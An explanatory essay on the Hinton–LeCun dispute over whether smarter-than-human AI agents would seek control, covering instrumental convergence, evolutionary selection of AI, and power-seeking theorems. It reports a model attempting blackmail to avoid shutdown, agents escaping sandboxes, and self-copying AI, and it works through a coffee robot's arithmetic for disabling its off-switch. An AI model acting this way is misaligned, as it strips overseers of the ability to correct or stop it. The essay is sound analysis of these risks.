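# Hinton and LeCun on whether intelligent AI agents will seek control

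## The two researchers and their exchanges since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun did much of the early work behind today's artificial intelligence, and they disagree about whether AI systems smarter than people would try to take control from them. Hinton expects they would, because control helps with almost any goal. LeCun expects they would not, because he thinks the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come from intelligence alone.

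LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton. They and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind the current AI boom. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and has since won a Nobel Prize. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta from 2018 to 2025. He is now executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs, and a professor at New York University, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture* (2026).

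### Drives and subgoals

Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between a drive, which is wanting something for its own sake, and a subgoal, which is pursued only because it helps achieve something else. Suppose two neighbours both stand for chair of their residents' association. Anna is standing because she enjoys being in charge. Ben is standing because he wants the roof mended and the chair decides how the association spends its money. Anna has a drive and Ben has a subgoal, though their campaigns may look alike. If somebody else mended the roof, Ben would no longer have a reason to stand, but Anna would keep campaigning.

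LeCun mainly argues that machines will lack Anna's motive unless someone builds it in, while Hinton mainly argues that Ben's motive is enough to make them seek control. The two claims are compatible, which is one reason the men often seem not to answer each other's arguments.

### 2023

Hinton's departure from Google became public on Monday, 1 May 2023. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without his words reflecting on the company. He immediately raised the issue of control, telling CNN that people should "worry seriously about how we stop these things getting control over us", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On Tuesday he spoke to the BBC about what Fortune (2023) reported as a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power. On Wednesday he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI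 systems would learn how to manipulate people from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". Even if they couldn't pull levers themselves, he said, they could get people to pull them. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had no simple solution and wasn't sure there was one.

These views were fairly new for Hinton, who had once thought machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people and now guessed 5 to 20. But he was not asking for a halt. That spring he had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, because he thought the United States should not stop while countries such as China carried on.

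LeCun replied through MIT Technology Review, which had also interviewed Hinton. Hinton told the magazine that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He was already worrying about subgoals, the interim steps a system needs to carry out a task. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* connects that worry with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, experimental projects that linked chatbots with other programs to string simple tasks together. In his reply, LeCun said he expected "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected "the idea that machines will dominate humans simply because they are smarter".

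As the word "simply" shows, LeCun was denying that intelligence alone leads to dominance. Hinton was worried about intelligent systems that also have goals and can choose the means to reach them. LeCun's objection was therefore a good one to a cruder argument than Hinton's. LeCun's quoted words also do not mention Hinton; the journalists set the two statements side by side.

Hinton kept making his case separately through the autumn, predicting in October that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they would not switch it off (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). The direct exchanges began on the social network X at the end of that month, after Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to shut down competition and bring on strict regulation. Hinton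 posted a response to Ng. LeCun also responded to Ng's remark but avoided the word "lying". He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but wrong. He said they had "an unwarranted superiority complex", trusting themselves but not the public with the technology. He also said they believed that superhuman AI was just around the corner and would share all the characteristics of current large language models (LLMs). These are the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

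Hinton and LeCun then replied to each other's posts, according to VentureBeat. The dispute also involved policy. A week earlier, Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, while LeCun was praising Meta for releasing its models openly. LeCun also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about people who disagree on important things and remain good friends.

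The tone got sharper in November. LeCun had made light of the idea that an open-source Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, could take over. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton wrote. Later that month, Hinton wrote that by considering the risk of a takeover tiny, LeCun was putting "a big weight on his own opinion" and almost none on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts. LeCun replied, "the assumptions you and those equally qualified experts are making are wrong." Both posts appear in Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*.

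A hypothetical calculation illustrates Hinton's charge. Suppose the other experts put the risk at 10 percent and LeCun's own reasoning puts it at zero. If LeCun gives their view a tenth of the weight, his estimate becomes 1 percent. To reach one in ten thousand, he would have to give their view a thousandth of the weight, which is very little for people with the same credentials as his.

LeCun's answer still has some force. If the worried experts all rely on one assumption, a hundred of them provide little more evidence than one. But to conclude that the risk is tiny, LeCun has to be nearly certain that the assumption is false, and his post gave no reason for that certainty. Hinton's charge also applies to Hinton himself, who should give LeCun's opinion some weight. At most, the charge is a reason for both men to be less sure, and it cannot settle who is right about machines.

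*Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of both men, describes the late-November round as mainly about whether deep learning understands anything and how to regulate AI. Marcus sided with LeCun on understanding, where he thought Hinton had only an intuition. On risk and regulation, he thought LeCun was the one without a plausible argument, "just a hope" that things would turn out alright. He thought the overall winner was the physicist Max Tegmark, who had joined the dispute and whose remarks on regulation he considered almost entirely true. Neither Hinton nor LeCun said much on X about why he expected machines to seek control, or not to. Hinton gave his reasons in a New Yorker profile published on 13 November, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023). He called "get more control" a very general subgoal that helps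 with almost all goals, and said that nobody knows how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting it.

### 2025

In June 2025, Hinton summarized LeCun's position on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, without LeCun there to respond. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Hinton calls LeCun a friend and says he believes, roughly, that people will always be in control because they build these systems, and that "we'll build them to be obedient". Hinton put Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is confident that superintelligent AI would wipe everybody out, at the other end, and called both positions extreme. When the host, Steven Bartlett, asked which he would bet on, Hinton said he didn't know and that the probability lay somewhere in between.

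This summary is fair but incomplete. LeCun does think engineers can make AI obedient by building in guardrails that rule out certain actions. But in May 2023 he made a different claim, that smarter machines have no tendency to dominate in the first place. Someone could doubt that the guardrails would work and still agree with that claim.

Hinton and LeCun came closest to a point-by-point exchange on 9 July 2025. The journalist Nicholas Thompson had interviewed LeCun the day before, and in Geneva he put LeCun's points to Hinton, who joined by video. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) has the transcript.

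LeCun first argued that current AI cannot become very powerful because it learns mostly from text, has no model of the world, and cannot plan. Hinton said it was improving in all these respects and that LLMs were already very good at persuading people. Thompson challenged him with an Apple paper in which reasoning models broke down as logic problems got harder. Hinton thought people had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. He said that giving up on a very hard problem does not show that someone is incapable of reasoning, and that a smarter system might not find the same problem hard.

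Thompson then relayed LeCun's view that LLMs are useful tools and that nothing can go very wrong with them. Hinton cited a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off.

The last point bears most directly on control. LeCun had told Thompson that AI was unlikely to end up at odds with people, because somebody would have to design the bad intention into it. Hinton replied that nobody would need to. He said that an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, has to be able to create subgoals, just as anyone travelling from Switzerland to North America first needs to get to an airport. An agent with things to get done, he argued, will see that more power would help. He first said that such systems would "get a self-preservation instinct", then corrected himself, saying it would not be an instinct because they would work it out. The correction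 addresses LeCun's objection by conceding that the machine may have no inborn drive. Thompson was relaying LeCun's points to Hinton but not Hinton's replies to LeCun, so we don't know how LeCun would have responded.

By December 2025, Hinton was also arguing for building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that, as Zhao (2025) quotes him, "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother."

### 2026

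On 15 May 2026, the investor Jacob Effron interviewed LeCun for a podcast episode whose full title ends "Why Hinton is Wrong". Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) includes a segment on why his views diverged from those of Hinton and Bengio. Hinton was not present, just as LeCun had been absent from Hinton's podcast appearance the year before. LeCun argues that LLMs are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions. He also considers them intrinsically unsafe, and his optimism is about machines of a different design.

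By the autumn the two were again discussing the question, though separately. In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun dismissed a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, blaming "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have held them. Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

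On 12 October, at a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development down. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that he gave two reasons. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear suddenly. Neither reason concerns drives. The first will no longer hold if machines become as capable as LeCun expects, and he will then have to rely on his argument about evolution.

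The Guardian published an interview with Hinton the next day. The critic he answered by name was Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton pointed to AI agents that go rogue and communicate with one another. Only a few years earlier, he said, people had called that idea science fiction, "and it's all happened." Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, adds that Hinton and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter that same day calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

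Hinton's statements in November were bleaker. Early in the month he said that people might have been better off never developing AI, as TechRadar reported in *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*. He was then due to warn an informal European Council summit about superintelligence. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quotes him, in Danish translation, as saying he had been going around telling people that "these things" are getting smarter than us and that we should really worry. A day later, on 14 November, he warned that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI, which Burne (2026) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* as EU leaders debated regulation.

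### Common ground and the risk estimates

Hinton and LeCun agree that machines will become smarter than people, but they disagree about when this will happen and what kind of machine it will be. Hinton said in October 2026 that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. LeCun expects slower progress and a different design from the LLM. He expects the rest of the industry to recognise the need for a new design by early 2027. This dispute about timing is separate from the one about control. If LeCun is right about LLMs, the systems that replace them will still have goals, and Hinton's argument about subgoals will still need to be assessed for those systems.

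Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In March 2023 he would only say that it was "not inconceivable". The period the estimate covers has varied. He gave no time limit in June 2025, agreed in Geneva to about 20 percent within 20 years, and in 2026 the range was for "the coming decades". He has never presented it as a calculation. In June 2025 he called it "just gut", based on the thought that people are still the ones making these systems and are "pretty ingenious", and in Geneva he said there was no really good way to estimate such numbers. Huang complained that the figure is "not grounded on science", but Hinton had more or less said so himself.

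LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Fortune's headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to the rogue-agent incidents, which LeCun called "totally preventable".

Hinton replies to people who find his number too vague that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10 percent chance of crashing. This works as a reply to Huang's complaint about precision, since a 5 percent chance would also keep most people off the bus, but not as a reply to LeCun, who sees no reason to expect a crash.

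## LeCun's argument that the desire to dominate comes from evolution

LeCun was making this argument several years before he and Hinton began to disagree in public. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set it out on 26 September 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. He returned to it in a 2023 social media post, the subject of The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, in which he predicted that humans would stay on top even after machines became smarter. He went through it again in March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Put together, the three versions have four premises:

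1. A desire to dominate is a drive, and a creature or machine has it only if something has built it in.
2. Evolution built this drive into social species with hierarchies, such as humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. It did not build it into orangutans, which live mostly alone.
3. The drive does not grow with intelligence. The smartest people rarely rule, and most of them don't want to.
4. People design AI systems, whereas natural selection shaped animals. AI systems will therefore have the drive only if someone puts it in.

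If all this is right, an AI system could become far smarter than people without wanting to rule them.

### The comparison with animals

Zador and LeCun think intelligence is like horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to dominate. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and leave offspring. People are therefore used to seeing intelligence and the wish to dominate together, and they expect to find both in machines.

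A drive presumably has to come from somewhere, but the phrase "built in" can mislead because it suggests that someone chose to put the drive there. Evolution gave chimpanzees their drive to dominate without planning to, and an AI developer's training process might also instil a drive that the developer never intended.

The orangutan is a weaker example than LeCun suggests. He told Fridman that non-social species like orangutans don't have the desire to dominate. He and Zador had been more careful in their Scientific American essay, where they wrote that females do not seek dominance but that competing males occasionally fight over them. Primatologists describe rank among wild adult males. Some males grow wide cheek pads and a large throat sac and give loud, far-carrying calls, while others go without these features for years after they can breed. Males with cheek pads tolerate each other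 poorly, and one often dominates an area. Orangutans lack the group hierarchies of chimpanzees and baboons, but the males do compete for dominance.

The essay's other example, the Asian elephant, fits LeCun's later explanation less well. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. If sociality produced the drive to dominate, the females should have more of it. Zador and LeCun suggested in 2019 that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, which fits both species better. Evolution probably linked testosterone to fighting because males compete for something scarce and the winners get it. If so, the question for AI is whether the systems will ever compete for anything scarce. LeCun thinks they won't compete with us. According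 to The Decoder, he says that nobody designs AI to fight humans for resources, and that survival and reproduction are not its main goals.

An intelligent species with no dominance at all would disprove the claim that the wish to dominate follows automatically from intelligence. But it would tell us little about what machines will want, because every animal in the comparison evolved. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave much like a biological organism. LeCun would agree, but the warning applies to reassuring examples from animals as well as to frightening ones. It also applies to Hinton, who often points out that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones.

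Rank is also different from control. Baboons and wolves compete for rank within their own group, but the worry about AI is closer to the power that people have over gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?* People gained this power while pursuing other goals, such as clearing forest for farmland, and not by seeking status among gorillas.

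LeCun discussed a version of this worry with Fridman. He called it preposterous to think that a smarter species would eliminate us "simply because they don't care about us". He argued that AI systems will not be a species competing with ours and will not have the desire to dominate. The second reason does little to answer the worry, since humans did not endanger gorillas out of a desire to dominate them. The first would help if true, but that again depends on whether AI systems will compete for resources.

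### Intelligence and goals

LeCun's evidence about people is casual. He told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, a remark Belshaw quotes in *AI, domination, and moral character*. But Einstein's lack of power doesn't show that he didn't want it. LeCun made the point better in his 2023 post by asking who wants to dominate as well as who succeeds. In the same post, he compared future AI to clever staff who don't want to replace their boss.

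He also told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of many skills, so one cannot really rank two very different creatures by it. This view is reasonable but somewhat inconsistent with his remark a few minutes later that orangutans are almost as smart as we are. The comparison among people is easier to defend, because he accepts that IQ measures something approximate in humans.

In an essay discussed below, Boudry gives the example of chess computers. Engineers have been making them stronger for decades, and they now far outclass any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. This shows that skill can grow without a wish for power. But Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They expect companies to build systems with this awareness because such systems will be more powerful, and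 chess programs provide little evidence about how those systems would behave.

Hinton agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that a machine can be intelligent without sharing people's wishes, and he called this the "central difficulty" (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a general form of this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

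LeCun finds it reassuring that a very intelligent machine need not want power, while Hinton worries that it also need not want what is good for people. Both points are correct, but the two men disagree about whether engineers can choose the machine's goals. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that we will succeed in setting them. Hinton doubts this. He told the Toronto audience that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended.

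### Whether AI systems will evolve

The premise that AI is designed rather than evolved has attracted the most detailed scholarly criticism. Hinton has argued against it in lectures, separately from his argument about subgoals. He says that if AI systems compete for computing resources, those that get the most will become the most capable. Any system with a slightly stronger tendency to look after itself will tend to get more. Selection will then favour the more self-interested systems, and they could end up with the traits that LeCun attributes to our evolutionary past.

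This could work quickly. Suppose two versions of an AI agent start in equal numbers, and one is slightly less likely to give up computing time and so makes 10 percent more copies of itself each round. Even if nobody wanted agents with this trait, after 50 rounds they would outnumber the others by more than 100 to 1.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks developed a fuller argument of this kind in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents work best against their rivals, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He also expects people to hand over more and more decisions to them because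 competitors are doing the same.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Dogs vary and inherit their temperaments, and breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, which has made many breeds meek. They argue that selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce. AI is so far more like a domesticated animal, because people have decided what to build and release. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

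This adds a breeder to the calculation above. If developers inspect the stubborn agents and delete a fifth of them in every round, the 10 percent advantage becomes a 12 percent loss. After 50 rounds, the other version outnumbers the stubborn one by about 600 to 1.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that commercial competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and partly because of regulation. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

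The most interesting objection they consider is that a clever AI system could work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real motives. They answer that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so the objection is circular. This answer works if self-interest can come only from evolution, but it works less well if the initial self-interest could come from elsewhere, such as an agent's reasoning that it has to keep running to finish its task.

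Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They point to decades of experiments in which simple self-copying programs evolved cheating, parasitism and deception. One of their examples is Tierra, a digital environment where programs compete for memory and processing time and nobody chooses the winners.

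They had three main objections to the comparison with domestication, which Boudry quotes and answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*:

- **Breeders select AI for intelligence.** Farmers selected cattle for milk and not for outwitting farmers, so they stayed in control. With AI, selection is closing the gap in intelligence that makes control possible. Boudry replies with the chess computers.
- **Nobody is in charge of the breeding.** Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has released it openly. Boudry says the same was true of medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish.
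- **Later users may want other traits.** A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for hacking ability. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but says that the harm would come from human intentions and not from blind evolution.

Boudry's last answer is biologically correct but not very reassuring, because if a criminal breeds an agent to evade shutdown, it will do so whatever we call the process.

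The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, says that AI systems can inherit acquired improvements and redesign themselves instead of waiting for lucky mutations, and it quotes Steels calling the potential speed "deeply alarming". Boudry and Friederich, however, think deliberate redesign makes AI development less like natural selection and so less likely to produce selfishness.

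In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer a short commentary that Boudry published in PNAS. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Among the hypothetical agents, the stubborn version still spreads if inspectors catch only one stubborn agent in twenty, and after 50 rounds it outnumbers the other version by about 9 to 1. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. The researchers say that this is not yet a result of evolution but that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulators to act before the evidence is complete.

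Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that for thousands of years breeders knew nothing about the underlying genetics, yet they still domesticated dogs. He also objects to the appeal to precaution, because banning a technology has downsides too, as he thinks the opposition to nuclear power showed. On deception, he says that language models only reproduce patterns from human writing, and that whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies. He grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. Imitation is also a problem for LeCun's premise, because a system trained on human writing could imitate human status-seeking without anyone designing it to. This problem may be limited to LLMs, which LeCun wants to replace.

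Boudry and Friederich seem to have the better case about the present state of AI. People still choose which models to train, release and withdraw, and most customers want helpful ones. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Boudry also thinks that AI systems will probably start reproducing in the wild at some point, by accident or through malice. He supports a ban on releasing agents that can copy themselves. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world. Rana and Singh (2026) complain in a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that regulators still have no measurable way to tell when a system has moved from one kind of selection to the other.

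LeCun's fourth premise, that AI systems will lack an evolved desire to dominate, therefore holds only as long as people control how those systems are copied and selected. He can't use the premise by itself to show that people will stay in control, because it depends on their doing so.

### Other reasons to seek control

If people do keep that control, and no developer ever builds in a desire to dominate, LeCun will have ruled out one reason for a machine to seek control. To conclude that it won't seek control at all, he would also need to show that only a desire to dominate leads anything to seek control. Ben is a counterexample, because he wanted to chair the residents' association only to get the roof mended.

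The online debate that followed the 2019 essay was largely about this gap and whether control would be useful to a machine as a subgoal. Boudry is sceptical. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that the idea "rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". But he and Friederich left the question outside the scope of their paper, and Zador and LeCun did not discuss it in their essay. The evidence about orangutans, Einstein and dog breeding cannot settle the question, because it all concerns what a creature wants for its own sake.

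## Hinton's argument that control is a useful subgoal

Hinton agrees with LeCun that machines lack our drives. In his May 2023 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said people have inherent motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI does not. He worried that someone would wire into AI systems "the ability to create their own subgoals", according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

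Hinton's argument has four steps. First, an agent has to form subgoals to do anything complicated. Second, more control helps with nearly every goal. Third, a capable agent will notice this. Fourth, it will therefore seek control, even if nobody has given it a wish to dominate. Few people dispute the first step, and the third is hard to deny for a machine smarter than people. Most of the disagreement is about the second step and about whether the conclusion follows, because something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting. For example, Ben might get a loose roof tile fixed faster if he chaired the residents' association, but decide that the repair isn't worth a year of meetings.

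Before Hinton took up the idea, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as continuing to run, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming smarter and gaining resources. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that both men wrote little about power as such, but that many if not all of the subgoals they listed are ways of gaining or keeping it.

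### The coffee robot

Suppose a robot gets 1 point for fetching a cup of coffee and has no other goal. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets back. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.9 points on average. If it disables the switch, it loses 0.02 points for the effort but is sure to deliver the coffee, so it scores 0.98. A robot that picks the option with the higher average score will therefore disable the switch.

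The robot protects itself only because it can't deliver coffee when it is off, not because it fears the switch or wants power. Its designers can change its choice by subtracting points for disabling the switch. Disabling the switch gains the robot 0.08 points, so any penalty above 0.08 is enough. If the chance that someone switches the robot off is 50 percent, the penalty has to exceed 0.48.

| Chance that someone switches the robot off | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Penalty needed |
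| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | none |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 | more than 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | more than 0.48 |

### Russell and LeCun in 2019

The example comes from an argument on Facebook in September 2019, after LeCun posted his Scientific American essay with Zador there. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument. A commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never seen him address the claim that power and survival help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot would press the button however small the risk of being switched off, with "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". He called this "a simple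 mathematical observation".

The mathematics is right, but "however small" holds only if disabling the switch loses the robot nothing. If it loses the robot 0.02 in value, a robot facing a 1 percent risk leaves the switch alone. Zador made a related objection, that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone catches the coffee robot tampering and shuts it down before it delivers. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.88, less than the 0.9 for leaving it alone. Russell answered that he had described a case in which switching off the human was the best solution, and that emotions had nothing to do with it. Zador's objection is a good one for weak robots, but it becomes less reassuring as robots get better at avoiding detection.

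LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He first replied that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee. The arithmetic supports this, since the robot has already earned the point and would only lose 0.02 points by disabling the switch.

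Many useful jobs last longer, though. Suppose the robot has to bring coffee every morning for a year, and each day there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 9 cups if it leaves the switch alone and 365 if it disables it. The penalty would now have to exceed about 356 points. Olds's own example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, has no natural end.

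LeCun's second reply was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, which are the penalties in this example. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" This is a stronger reply, because a large enough penalty reverses the robot's choice. But a penalty covers only the actions the designers thought of. If they subtract 0.5 points for disabling the switch, the robot could instead lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. It would lose only 0.03 points by doing so, leaving an expected score of 0.97. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly.

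LeCun answered that people can correct an objective when bad effects appear, as societies do with laws. He pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports both, because Facebook made the mistake and then fixed it. But Facebook's software could not plan to prevent the fix. If the coffee robot learns that its owner is about to reprogram it to make tea, it can expect to deliver less coffee, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to guard its switch.

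Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents would protect their goals in this way. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that in many simple decisions, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require agents to keep their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal to neglect. Even if that is correct, it shows only that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational. The coffee robot would still resist giving up its goal, because it chooses whatever action it expects to produce the most coffee.

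LeCun also claimed that subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and cited orangutans as evidence. In the coffee example, a subgoal's strength equals the share of the main goal that depends on it. Guarding the switch is worth up to 0.1 points when the risk of being stopped is 10 percent, and up to 0.5 when it is 50 percent. So LeCun's claim holds when people rarely interrupt an agent, though not when the agent expects them to stop it.

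As a last line of defence, LeCun said, people could physically attack a rogue machine or build a second machine specialised in neutralising it. He thought the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources. Russell called this kind of solution "frankly terrifying". Bengio, who was trying to summarise the two sides, took Russell to mean that the defending machines would have weapons and might have faulty objectives too. LeCun replied that they would be more like police, with authority only over AI systems.

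Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's own guess. LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair then, but companies have since turned LLMs into agents that plan and act.

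### Counting goals

The coffee robot example involves only one goal, so it can't show that control helps with nearly every goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general result. They cite Zador and LeCun's essay as an example of the view that worries about AI seeking control come from treating machines as if they were people.

An agent choosing between two doors illustrates the main idea. The first door leads to a single outcome, such as shutdown. The second leaves three other outcomes open, and the agent can choose among them later. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The favourite is therefore behind the second door three times in four (in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes).

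Turner and his co-authors proved results of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards. For example, if each outcome's value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, an agent with only one available outcome can expect 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect about 0.67.

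They then take any set of rewards and reshuffle it among the states in every possible way. If one choice leads to options like another's, but with different states, and to extra options as well, it is the best choice in at least half of the reshufflings. Shutdown usually appears in these models as a state the agent cannot leave, so most sets of rewards favour avoiding it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the minimum from half to three-quarters for a simple example. They also suggest that perhaps only one in a million sets of rewards would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

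These theorems have limits. Developers do not pick goals at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A trained system also may not pursue its reward the way the model assumes. The 2019 results apply only to agents that always make the best possible choice, although Turner and Tadepalli extended the approach to agents that choose less well, including some that learn from experience. Keeping three outcomes open is also far less than taking over. The 2019 paper conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

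In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the door example, this would mean that the first door leads to ten rooms where a robot can sit idle, instead of to a single off state. Ten of the 13 outcomes would then be behind that door, so the same counting would predict that most agents will choose it.

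Nobody would expect this to fool a clever robot, which would see that sitting idle in one room is much like sitting idle in another. But that expectation depends on an assumption about what the robot wants, and the counting was supposed to work without such assumptions. This is a serious problem for treating the theorem as a forecast of what AI systems will do. It doesn't affect the coffee robot argument, because we know what that robot wants.

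### How much control an agent would seek

Hinton's word "control" can mean anything from having a password to having power over the world, so it helps to separate three conclusions. The weakest is that an agent will seek some control to do its task. A stronger one is that it will resist people who try to stop it. The strongest is that it will seek control over humanity. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the claim that agents will pursue useful things such as power from the claim that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

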